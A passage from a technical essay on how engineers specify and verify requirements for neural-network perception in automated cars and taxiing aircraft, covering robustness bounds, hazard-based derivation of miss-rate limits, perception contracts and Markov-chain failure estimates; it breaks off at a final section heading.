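Bukhari and colleagues trained a small network to find the centre of a Lego road in camera images of 112 by 112 pixels. For one image, they allowed each input value to change by up to 0.001 on the normalised scale and calculated bounds on the network's output. The bounds on the horizontal position ran from pixel 9 to pixel 107. With changes of up to 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. Calculated bounds can be wider than the true range, so these results do not prove that the network is that sensitive, but they give no useful guarantee about where the road is.

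Even if every such proof succeeded, they would not establish φ, because the neighbourhoods leave out most real images. Suppose a bright car is in front of a dark background and the camera turns enough to shift the car one pixel sideways in the image. Colour values along the edge of the car may change by 150 or more. With ε = 2, the new image is far outside the neighbourhood of the old one, although it shows the same car a moment later.

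Geng and colleagues measured this gap on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only 0 per cent of the test images fell within the neighbourhoods of training images that a verifier could potentially prove safe. In one example, changing each pixel of a training image by at most 0.2 made the network read a 1 as an 8. Any provable neighbourhood of that image must therefore have a radius smaller than 0.2, but a test image of the same digit was much further away.

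Engineers cannot simply choose a larger ε. If a grey car is only 20 levels brighter than the road behind it, ε = 10 allows the car's pixels to become 10 levels darker and the road's 10 levels brighter, which makes the car disappear. The image then shows an empty road, but the robustness condition still requires the network to answer "car".

Robustness cannot be required at every image either. Seshia, Desai and colleagues call this condition global robustness in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A series of steps, each no larger than ε, can turn any image into any other. If no step may change the label, all images must have the same label, and the network is useless as a classifier. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker condition that allows changes near the boundary between two labels, where the network is unsure. This condition no longer forces all images to have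 the same label, but a network can satisfy it and still be confident in a wrong label.

The neighbourhoods also contain the wrong kind of variation. NSF's *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts small changes to pixel values with real disturbances such as rain, fog and man-made changes to the scene. Fog changes many pixels by a large amount in a regular pattern. A neighbourhood with a small ε excludes that pattern and includes vast numbers of noise patterns that no weather produces. An assurance case can therefore use local robustness as good evidence against one specific cause of misperception.

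### Whether labelled data are already the requirement

Labelled images partly serve as a formal requirement, because each label is precise and a program can check whether the network's output matches it. The collision-avoidance table works the same way, since it also contains a finite number of answers.

The difference is how much of the input space the list can cover. A grid with 20 values for each of five inputs has 3.2 million points, and a table can store an answer for every one. Cofer suggests that for some simple systems engineers can test the operating domain at high resolution, or round each input to a value in the training data so that the network never receives a new one. For camera images, even a data set of a billion labels would leave almost every possible input without an answer. Most of those inputs are noise, but nobody can define the boundary between noise and real images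 that would be needed to exclude them.

A program that stored all the labelled images and answered "no car" for every other image would meet the requirement but be dangerous on the road. Developers guard against this by testing on images kept out of training. This is a statistical test, so its result depends on how well those images represent the operating domain, which developers cannot determine from the labels.

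Labels also don't show which errors matter. They give equal weight to a miss at 60 metres and one at 10 metres, where the braking system also has its radar. Seshia and colleagues argue that engineers must judge misclassifications by their effect on the whole system. That effect depends on the brakes, the radar and the road, so more images would not reveal it.

Geng and colleagues define X by a pattern of activity inside the network instead of a neighbourhood. The pattern consists of the internal units that are active for nearly all training images of a digit. The patterns they could verify covered up to 84 per cent of the MNIST test images, compared with 0 per cent for neighbourhoods. However, a pattern describes how the network responds to an image, not what the image shows. In one experiment, the loosest pattern for zero matched 967 of the 980 test images of a zero, but also 20 images of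 other digits. A proof that every matching image receives the label "zero" would include those 20. A stricter pattern matched only one image of another digit, but it matched only 775 of the zeros.

The requirement φ does not have to be a complete definition of a car. The objection is strongest against requiring such a definition before training, because that would defeat the purpose of using learning. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes it as a virtue of neural networks that they do not need an explicit specification, since this makes them suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail. But φ only has to be strong enough for the system branch of the argument, and it can refer to measurements made outside the image. For example, a program can check "the estimated distance is within 2 metres of the measured one" on any frame for which someone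 has measured the distance. That is enough for testing, but a verifier needs the correct distance for every image in X, including images that nobody has ever taken.

### How researchers describe the difficulty

Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a network that imitates human perception. Five years later, Cofer still ranked perception as the hardest application of machine learning in aviation to verify, citing both the size of the networks and their requirements. He expected simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs to be able to meet the most demanding certification levels, but excluded networks that take in images.

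Work from 2025 and 2026 describes similar difficulties. The NSF report states that formal verification often cannot handle properties that concern the meaning of an input, because they typically have no analytical form. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) calls requirements on deep networks "notoriously difficult to check" and adds that guarantees often depend on simplified assumptions. This is weaker evidence on perception than the NSF report, because it concerns deep networks in general and checking requirements more than writing them.

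Query languages have improved. In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues criticized VNN-LIB for having no exact definition and for allowing a query to refer to only one network at a time. The version that Roy and colleagues define in 2026 removes both limitations and also lets a query refer to values inside a network. Engineers can now state a requirement more precisely and connect several networks in one query, but they still have to supply the requirement's content.

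Seshia and colleagues recommend starting from the vehicle, whose requirement is much easier to formalise. For the emergency-braking system, they write it as

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", AV is the automated vehicle, and x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and of an object in its environment. While the vehicle is moving, its distance from the object must stay above Δ. The formula contains no pixels and no definition of a car, so it avoids the obstacles that the image creates, but it also contains no requirement on the network. Dreossi and colleagues used a requirement of this kind to narrow their search for dangerous errors, but Seshia and colleagues say that the resulting constraints are not a specification of the network.

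## Deriving the perception requirement from hazards

Engineers can derive a requirement on the network from a requirement on the vehicle, such as the distance formula of Seshia and colleagues. They work backwards from a collision to the perception errors that would cause it. The numbers and calculations in the example below are illustrative and do not come from any published system.

### From a braking distance to a run of misses

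A car drives at 25 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 25² / (2 × 6) ≈ 52.1 metres to stop. Its radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres, and its perception network can detect it in camera images from 100 metres. If the network never detects the obstacle, the car brakes only for the last 30 metres and hits it at √(25² − 2 × 6 × 30) ≈ 16.3 metres per second. Below √(2 × 6 × 30) ≈ 19 metres per second, the car can stop in time using the radar alone, so the requirement φ does not have to cover those speeds.

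At ten frames per second, the car travels 2.5 metres between frames. If the first frame is at 100 metres, the last one that leaves enough room to stop is at 52.5 metres, which makes 20 frames. Suppose the car brakes fully as soon as the network detects the obstacle once, and keeps braking. It then hits the obstacle only if the network misses it in all 20 frames. The requirement could be:

φ₁: in the 20 frames between 100 and 52.5 metres, the network detects the obstacle at least once.

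This is far weaker than the φ of Kaur and colleagues, which allows no misses, but it is enough to prevent the collision. In the worst case, at the highest speed of 20 metres per second, the car would have 34 frames to detect the obstacle.

A car that brakes hard after one detection also brakes hard after every false positive. Suppose the designers therefore make it wait for three consecutive detections. The third must come no later than 52.5 metres, and the requirement changes:

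φ₂: in the same 20 frames, the network detects the obstacle at least three times in a row.

The car can now crash even if the network detects the obstacle in 14 of the 20 frames, because a miss in every third frame prevents three detections in a row. Six misses can now cause a crash that previously took 20, although the network hasn't changed. A team that derives φ therefore has to know how the rest of the software uses each detection.

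### Misses that persist from frame to frame

Suppose the network misses the obstacle in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in 20 consecutive frames is 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. Under the three-detection rule, the car brakes too late in about one approach in 90,000. Now suppose the network always detects nine obstacles out of ten and never detects the tenth. The miss rate per frame is still 0.1, but the car hits one obstacle in ten under either rule.

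Even a small share of persistent failures can dominate the probability of a long run of misses. Suppose a network misses one obstacle in a thousand in every frame, perhaps because of its unusual shape, and misses each of the others in a tenth of the frames, independently from frame to frame. Its miss rate per frame is about 0.1, but the probability of 20 misses in a row is about 0.001, compared with 10⁻²⁰ if all misses were independent.

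Missed detections are likely to persist to some extent in practice, because successive frames show the same obstacle in the same light through the same lens. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector finds it. In one example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector finds a car for some time, misses it for three time steps, and then finds it again. *TRIM* (2026) offers less direct evidence. Its monitor predicts missed objects from activity inside a LiDAR detector, and works better with a sequence of frames than with a single one. A manufacturer cannot determine from either result how often its own network will miss the same object 20 times in a row.

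φ therefore has to address dependence between frames. It can limit the probability of the whole sequence, for example to one approach in a million, and engineers then have to test complete approaches. Or it can limit the miss rate per frame, in which case the assurance case also needs a justified assumption about how misses cluster.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a limit per frame for a system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The safety assessment allows the perception component to overlook a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The component examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign at least seven times. If each miss has probability p and the misses are independent,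 the requirement is

Σₖ₌₇¹² C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ < 2 × 10⁻⁴

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 12 images. The inequality holds for p up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the limit at 0.1.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for defining the requirement, provided that engineers verify the network with realistic sequences. This argument holds only if they also check the limit per taxi operation, which Pai includes as a separate requirement. For example, a network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images meets the limit of 0.1 per image but overlooks signs 500 times as often as the safety objective allows. Pai also leaves out false alarms and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

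### The gap between crash rates and detection rates

Earlier assurance cases often contained no calculation of this kind. *Safety case templates for autonomous systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides sample arguments for users to adapt to systems with machine learning. Salay and colleagues single out two of its sample claims: that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence, and that the object detector YOLOv3 identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The templates do not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

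Engineers can test both claims, but the claim about the detector does not support the claim about the vehicle. The missing 13 per cent might consist of distant lights that the network will detect in plenty of time as the car gets closer. Or it might include every red light with a low sun behind it, in which case the car would drive through those lights. Raising the figure to 95 per cent would prevent no crashes if all the additional detections were of distant lights.

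According to Pai, the available guidance in aviation, too, does not clarify how the performance requirements for a machine-learning component should follow from a safety objective.

Salay and colleagues designed their linking module to close this gap and call its template the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). The template's top claim sets a limit on the rate of crashes caused by misperceptions, and its lowest claims set limits on single-frame error rates, which developers can measure.

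### Hazardous misperception patterns

ISCaP starts from the perception task, such as "detect and locate the vehicles around the car". The ground-truth function T defines this task and does not depend on the network, so engineers can derive most of the argument before they choose a network.

A drive is a sequence of states, each a snapshot of the car and its surroundings at the time of one frame. A misperception pattern is a set of drives that contain particular misperceptions. The simplest patterns, such as a false negative within 20 metres (FN₂₀), concern a single frame. Engineers can build longer patterns from them, such as "FN₂₀ in at least 30 per cent of the frames".

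Whether such a pattern is dangerous depends on the situation. A hazard-sensitive scenario, which ISCaP calls a "hazardous behaviour sensitive scenario", is a set of drives in which a particular mistake by the car would lead to a crash, given how other road users react. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left and an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop, so turning would cause a collision but waiting would not.

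A hazardous misperception pattern combines a scenario with the misperceptions that would cause the mistake. For the left turn, the misperceptions are sequences in which the network misses the oncoming vehicle, or misjudges its position or speed, for long enough that the car starts to turn. In the braking example, the scenario is an approach to a stationary obstacle at more than 19 metres per second. The misperceptions are 20 misses in a row or, under the three-detection rule, any sequence without three consecutive detections. For a system that keeps a car centred in its lane, the misperceptions would be errors in the estimated position instead of misses.

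### From crashes to single frames

The top claim limits the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash due to misperception:

P(crash) ≤ γ

Nobody can gather evidence for this directly, because it covers every possible crash of this kind. Salay and colleagues therefore divide the crashes by hazard:

P(crash) = P(crash outside the listed hazards) + Σᵢ P(crash in hazard i)

The equation is correct if no drive belongs to two hazards. If two hazards overlap, engineers can treat the overlap as a separate hazard. They can then use γ as a risk budget, giving each hazard a share and reserving some for unlisted hazards.

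The probability for each hazard has three factors:

P(crash in hazard i) = P(crash | scenario i, pattern i) × P(pattern i | scenario i) × P(scenario i)

From right to left, these are how often the scenario occurs, how often the network produces the dangerous pattern in it, and how often the pattern ends in a crash. Engineers can cautiously set the crash factor to 1. The formula leaves out any crash in the scenario that happens without the pattern, so a separate claim has to rule such crashes out:

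P(crash | scenario i, no pattern i) = 0

Evidence for this claim can come from a safety analysis, or from simulations that check whether every crash in the scenario involved the pattern.

A network's error rate can change dramatically with the weather, the light or the colour of an object. ISCaP therefore divides each scenario by conditions that affect perception but not the way the car drives:

P(pattern i | scenario i) = Σⱼ P(pattern i | scenario i, condition j) × P(condition j | scenario i)

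Data on how common a condition is can come from outside the project. For example, weather services record rain and fog, and sales statistics show how common each colour of car is.

The last step goes from sequences to single frames. Let p be the probability that the network makes the relevant error in one frame, in scenario i and under condition j. Engineers need a function F for which

P(pattern i | scenario i, condition j) ≤ F(p)

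F encodes the assumption about how misses in different frames depend on each other. In the braking example with φ₁, F(p) = p²⁰ if the misses are independent, and F(p) = p if the network misses an obstacle either in every frame or in none. F can differ between conditions. Salay and colleagues suggest that position errors due to rain may be independent from one frame to the next, while errors due to an oncoming car's reflective surface will persist across frames.

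Developers estimate p on test frames that match the scenario and the condition. They count only the errors that belong to the pattern, so a missed car in a side street has no effect on the result for a stopped car ahead. If the measured rate is m in n frames, the upper limit at 99 per cent confidence is approximately

m + 2.58 √(m(1 − m) / n)

In the modular pattern, φ consists of these limits on p together with the assumptions behind F. After retraining, developers can measure the rates again on the same test sets.

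The steps between the claims are purely mathematical, so the top claim follows if the lower claims and the assumptions are true. Only the lowest claims depend on generalising from evidence. The assumptions are that the hazards do not overlap, the conditions together cover every case, F is a true upper limit, the test frames represent the operating domain, and the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

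### The stopped car in numbers

Salay and colleagues apply the template to one hazard, a stopped car ahead in a small city with a speed limit of 40 kilometres per hour. The perception network is PointPillars, which detects objects in LiDAR scans at ten frames per second. The test data come from KITTI and show daytime driving in clear summer weather.

The car normally brakes gently, at 2.01 metres per second squared, and can brake at up to 2.86 in an emergency. If it loses the stopped car on the way, it stops braking and may accelerate. A physical calculation and simulations show that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames, and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. The network's output first goes to a tracker, a program that follows objects over time and drops one only after nine consecutive misses. Salay and colleagues add the two numbers and conclude that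 a crash requires at least 14 misses. A gentle stop from the speed limit takes 55 frames, so if misses are independent,

F(p) = Σₖ₌₁₄⁵⁵ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

They distinguish crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
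| Upper limit on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper limit on F(p) | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution (product of the last two) | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash and that there is a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. The approaching car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so it completes about 0.0022 approaches per frame. Multiplying this by the total per approach gives an upper limit of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

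Because a frame lasts only a tenth of a second, this small number corresponds to about one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or 320 per million miles. The sample claim from Bloomfield and colleagues allows 89 per million miles for all hazards combined. The true rate could be much lower because the assumptions are cautious, but the case study does not establish this.

The calculation shows where more evidence would help. Crowded scenes are rare but account for 89 per cent of the total, although the network missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their confidence limit, 0.110, is high because it is based on only 67 frames, with about three misses. It is probably still too low, because the approximation used to calculate it is unreliable with so few misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives about 0.154, which would make the total about 16 times higher. Testing more frames from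 crowded scenes might lower the limit considerably without any change to the network.

The figure of 14 misses also has a weakness, because a tracker can bridge nine misses only for a car it is already following. If the network misses the stopped car from the start of the approach, the approaching car does not begin to brake. By the case study's own figures, 12 missed frames would then be enough to cause a crash.

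Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, avoid this problem by giving the tracker no credit. They work backwards from dangerous interruptions in braking to errors in the tracker's output, and then to errors in the detector's. In their example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes gently for a stationary car over 150 frames, and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared if necessary. It can lose almost two seconds of braking before a collision becomes possible. If the network misses the stationary car in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames, its misses cannot cause a crash. The order of the misses does not matter, because they take the worst case for each total. They rely on a theorem that one long interruption is worse than several short ones, but do not include the proof.

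They also distinguish crashes by severity. An impact in the most serious class, above 10.3 metres per second, can happen only if braking is lost for more than 3.57 seconds. A manufacturer can therefore limit the probability of long interruptions more strictly than that of short ones. ISCaP can accommodate this with a parallel argument for each level of severity.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), by other researchers, uses the stopped-car case with the same figures: nine missed detections to lose the track and five more to cause a crash. A manufacturer could not simply copy these figures, because the first depends on the tracker and the second on the brakes, the speed and the frame rate.

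### Where the derivation can fail

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in the case study. Salay and colleagues accept it for typical cars but concede that if a network misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. They propose a separate F for such cars. If one stopped car in a thousand were of this kind, the probability of the pattern would be at least 0.001 per approach, ten times their total for all scenes.

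The list of hazards may also be incomplete. Salay and colleagues leave this problem to the vehicle's main argument, which needs a complete hazard analysis anyway, and reserve part of the risk budget for whatever the list omits. To estimate that part, they suggest using a list of crash scenarios from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 per cent could be a basis for the reserve. They point out that this assumes driverless cars crash in the same ways as human drivers and that unreported crashes do not matter.

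The assumption about human drivers is hard to defend for perception errors. A person rarely brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, but a false positive can make a driverless car do so. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list being hit from behind as the resulting hazard. The 0.6 per cent figure is also a share of crashes, so engineers would have to combine it with a crash rate before comparing it with γ. In the case study, the reserve has no numerical value, so the top claim has no numerical limit.

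Another difficulty is that the network may influence how often a scenario occurs. Salay and colleagues reply that replacing the network should not normally change this, so the vehicle's main argument can supply the rate. They allow one exception, a car designed to compensate for the network's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads where the network performs poorly. False positives could be another exception, because a car that often brakes for no reason will more often force the driver behind it to react quickly. The manufacturer would then have to measure the scenario rate again after changing the network, and could reuse less of the argument.

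Errors in the scenario rate matter because the formula multiplies by that rate to calculate the crash rate. Even rare perception failures add up when a car meets hazards often. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car whose perception system briefly overlooks a hazard with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in each hazardous state. After 9,100 hours of operation, the probability of a serious accident is 0.018.

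Finally, the top claim holds only if every other part of the vehicle works as designed. Salay and colleagues say that engineers can relax this assumption, for example by including the camera's failure rate in the claims. But engineers can do this only for parts they know to be relevant. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that components not usually classified as safety-relevant can still contribute to hazards, particularly in perception.

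Conditions that differ from those in the calculation can also invalidate φ, even when the parts work as designed. On a wet road, the car in the braking example might decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared. It would then need 78.1 metres to stop, and the network would have nine frames to detect the obstacle instead of 20. A network that first detected it in the tenth frame would satisfy φ₁, but the car would crash. The system team would have to restrict the operating domain to dry roads or derive a new φ, by hand or with an algorithm that computes it from a model of the vehicle.

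## Computing the perception requirement from the rest of the system

Engineers who derive φ by hand must repeat the work whenever the brakes, the speed limit or the controller changes. A program can instead derive φ from models of the controller and the vehicle's motion, without a model of the network's inner workings. Depending on the method, the result is a rule about sequences of network outputs, a set of acceptable outputs for each position of the vehicle, or a probability of failure.

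### The weakest assumption

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyse only the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, leaving out the network and its camera, so they don't need to describe how images arise. They represent the controller and dynamics as a transition system, which is a finite set of states and the events that lead from one to another. Their program allows the network to output anything and computes the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the outputs that keeps the system safe.

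Let M now stand for the controller and dynamics, and N for the camera and network together. The weakest assumption is the φ for which, whatever N is,

M ∥ N ⊨ ψ if and only if N ⊨ φ

The modular pattern needs only the "if" direction. The "only if" direction means that every network that would keep the modelled system safe satisfies φ. This avoids one fault of the φ in the emergency-braking case, which was stronger than safety requires.

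In a toy example of the computation, a robot drives along a corridor three cells wide, and its network reports which cell it is in. If the report is "left", the controller moves the robot one cell to the right. If it is "right", the controller moves the robot one cell to the left, and if it is "centre", the robot goes straight ahead.

| True cell | After "left" | After "centre" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
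| Left | Centre | Left | Hits the wall |
| Centre | Right | Centre | Left |
| Right | Hits the wall | Right | Centre |

With perfect reports the robot never hits a wall. Păsăreanu and colleagues recommend checking this first, because it exposes faults in the controller that no network could make up for. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds an error state for hitting a wall and allows any report in any cell.
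2. It hides the steering commands, so that only the true cells and the reports remain visible.
3. It traces the error backwards through every step that the network cannot influence. In the left cell, the report "right" makes the controller steer into the wall before the network can report again, so the report itself now counts as the error.
4. It merges situations that share the same visible history. If any of them is an error, the merged state counts as an error too.
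5. It adds a state without restrictions for events that never occur in the model, since there is no reason to forbid them.
6. It deletes the error state and every transition into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

For the robot, the network must not report "right" in the left cell or "left" in the right cell. In the centre it may report anything, because one wrong move from there does not reach a wall.

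This rule refers to the true cell, which the robot does not know while it is driving. The program can also compute an assumption that refers only to the reports. If the robot starts in the centre, the reports so far determine its position, and the rule is that the number of "left" reports and the number of "right" reports may never differ by more than one. If the robot could start in any cell, step 4 merges all three cells. The report "left" might then send the robot into the right-hand wall, and "right" might send it into the left-hand wall, so the rule allows only "centre". An accurate network would break this rule the first time it reported "left".

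### TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its perception network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading error in degrees. The safety properties require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and its heading to stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

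The model divides position into three intervals (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line) and heading into three as well, which gives nine true states and nine possible estimates. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. Together, the controller and dynamics have 99 states, and the assumption, which concerns only the estimates, has seven. With 101 position intervals, the model grew to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301. Computing that assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop. TaxiNet's size did not affect these figures, because the computation does not use the network.

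From the version of the assumption that includes true states, a second algorithm extracts a requirement for each true state. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading further right. In the model, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, so the requirement is

(right, heading right) ⇒ estimate ∈ {(centre, heading right), (right, heading straight), (right, heading right)}

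Two of the three permitted estimates are wrong but harmless. Engineers can check such a requirement on single labelled images, whereas the weakest assumption concerns sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network meeting all of these requirements also meets the weakest assumption. They report that their industry partner uses the requirements to help work out what the network has to do.

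### Perception contracts

The intervals in the TaxiNet model are coarse, so an aircraft 3 metres from the line is in the same state as one 7.9 metres from it. Perception contracts, which researchers at the University of Illinois developed, can work with exact positions instead. A contract assigns each true state x a set C(x) of allowed estimates.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract for a set K of safe states and a set E of environmental conditions, such as weather and light. Let h(x, e) be the estimate that the camera and network produce in state x under condition e, and next(x, y) the vehicle's next state if the controller receives the estimate y. The contract has to meet two conditions:

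- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ C(x) for every x in K and every e in E.
- Correctness: next(x, y) ∈ K for every x in K and every y in C(x).

Correctness makes K invariant. If the vehicle starts in K and every estimate is in the allowed set, it is still in K after one step and therefore after any number of steps. In the modular pattern, correctness belongs to the system branch, and conformance is the φ that the network branch has to establish.

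For example, let x be a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre, and let K be the positions from −1 to 1. In each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated distance y, so next(x, y) = x − y/2. The car stays in K exactly when y is between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2, and these limits define the largest correct contract. At the centre of the lane, the estimate may be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. At x = 1 it may be 3 metres too high but only 1 metre too low, because a low estimate makes the controller steer back too little. A single error limit for all positions would have to be 1 metre, half of what is safe at the centre.

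A contract for a real network also has to contain the estimates the network produces. Larger sets of allowed estimates make this easier, but they also make it harder to prove the control program safe. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) presents a method that first learns the centre of each set from perception data, then adjusts the set's shape and size so that the control program is safe. A program analysis tool then checks the control code with the contract in place of the network.

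Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learn both the centre and the size from data. To get the centre, they sample states and conditions, run the perception software on them and fit a function to the estimates. A second function gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the samples, such as 95 per cent, and a statistical bound determines how many samples they need. The resulting contract describes the perception software but may not be correct. If it is not, their algorithm refines it, partly by narrowing the conditions it covers, until it proves the system safe or finds a counterexample. To show that the search ends, they rely on an assumption about how the learned contracts converge, which they support with experiments.

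They tested the procedure on an automated landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres away down to the runway. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the procedure found ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the landing is safe. An assurance case could use such ranges to define the operating domain. Li and colleagues say that a low sun may make the system unsafe.

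Miao and colleagues simulated a car that keeps its lane and follows another car, using one network to detect vehicles and another to detect lanes. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks, whose conformance was incomplete, it was safe in only nine, all under clear skies. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car in front.

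They then used a contract to correct the estimates during the drive. Because the car does not know its true state, they reversed the contract. For each estimate, they computed the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acted on the most dangerous of these. This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8 per cent on average. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) takes a similar approach, using a function that maps each perceived value to its possible error.

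Miao and colleagues prove that the correction always works if the network conforms to the contract. They learned the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, but on test data the computed set contained the true state in only 91.2 per cent of cases. They attribute all 12 remaining failures to this gap. With the same perception networks, one controller was safe in all 15 of its previously unsafe scenarios and another in only six, so a conformance rate has little meaning unless the controller that uses the estimates is specified.

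### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

A network's contract does not show how likely an accident is if the network breaks it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) estimates this probability by replacing the camera and network with measured error rates. These rates come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each output for each true state. Developers usually produce this table anyway when they test a classifier.

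Suppose a robot is either in the centre or at the edge of a path, and its network produced the following results on 200 test images.

| True position | Reported "centre" | Reported "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Centre (100 images) | 95 | 5 |
| Edge (100 images) | 10 | 90 |

After "centre" the robot goes straight, and after "edge" it steers. In the centre, going straight keeps it there, but steering takes it to the edge. At the edge, steering brings it back to the centre, but going straight takes it off the path, which counts as a failure. Let c, e and f be the probabilities that the robot is in the centre, at the edge or off the path. One step later they are

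c′ = 0.95c + 0.90e
e′ = 0.05c
f′ = f + 0.10e

This model is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and on fixed probabilities. A robot that starts in the centre has a 0.005 probability of failing within two steps and a probability of about 0.38 of failing within 100, even though the network it relies on is right on 92.5 per cent of the test images. Programs called probabilistic model checkers do the same calculation for chains with many more states.

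Engineers can also start from an acceptable probability of failure and derive a requirement. For small error rates, the robot's probability of failure per step is roughly the product of the two rates. If both were 0.3 per cent, the probability of failure in 100 steps would be just under one in a thousand. A φ that limits the product lets developers trade one kind of error against the other.

The chain treats errors in different steps as independent, but real errors can persist from frame to frame. Suppose the robot's network never recognises the edge in one run out of ten, perhaps because of the lighting, and always recognises it in the other nine. The confusion matrix could be the same, but the probability of failure in 100 steps would be about 0.10 instead of 0.38. In the braking example of the hazard-based derivation, by contrast, persistent misses made a crash far more likely, so engineers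 cannot assume that treating errors as independent overestimates the risk.

For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues built the matrices from 11,108 images, dividing position into five intervals and heading into three. The network classified position correctly in 62 per cent of the images and heading in 70 per cent. It recognised 96 per cent of left headings but only 52 per cent of right headings, possibly because of where the camera was mounted. The model checker analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. When they added confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, the analysis slowed so much that they could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

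### Separate error rates for different conditions

A confusion matrix that pools all conditions can hide the dangerous ones. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network's heading accuracy was 91 per cent in bright images and 54 per cent in dark ones. They built a Markov chain for each lighting condition and computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the safe range during two consecutive periods of 20 steps. The figures below are the highest for any starting distribution in which the aircraft has a probability of at least 0.9 of being on the centre line and heading straight.

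| Light in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled images in both | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times the bright-day figure and little more than half the figure for darkness. With separate figures, a manufacturer could see that restricting the aircraft to bright conditions helps considerably, although failing in 3 per cent of such short runs would still be far too often. In a second study, a simulated race car failed with a probability of up to 0.069 on a circuit of four right turns and 0.338 on one of four left turns.

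Watson and colleagues also give a rule for cases where nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. Suppose that, for any starting distribution of the aircraft's state in a given set, the probability of failure during each period is at most ε, and the distribution after the period, given no failure, is also in that set. The probability of failure over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of the conditions. With ε = 0.01 and ten periods, the limit is about 0.096. The rule is cautious because it uses the worst-case failure probability for every period.

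All of these figures depend on the test images being representative of the conditions of use. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by combining an abstraction built from sample runs with a safety guarantee, then validating the guarantee offline in a deployment setting.

### What an assurance case can take from each method

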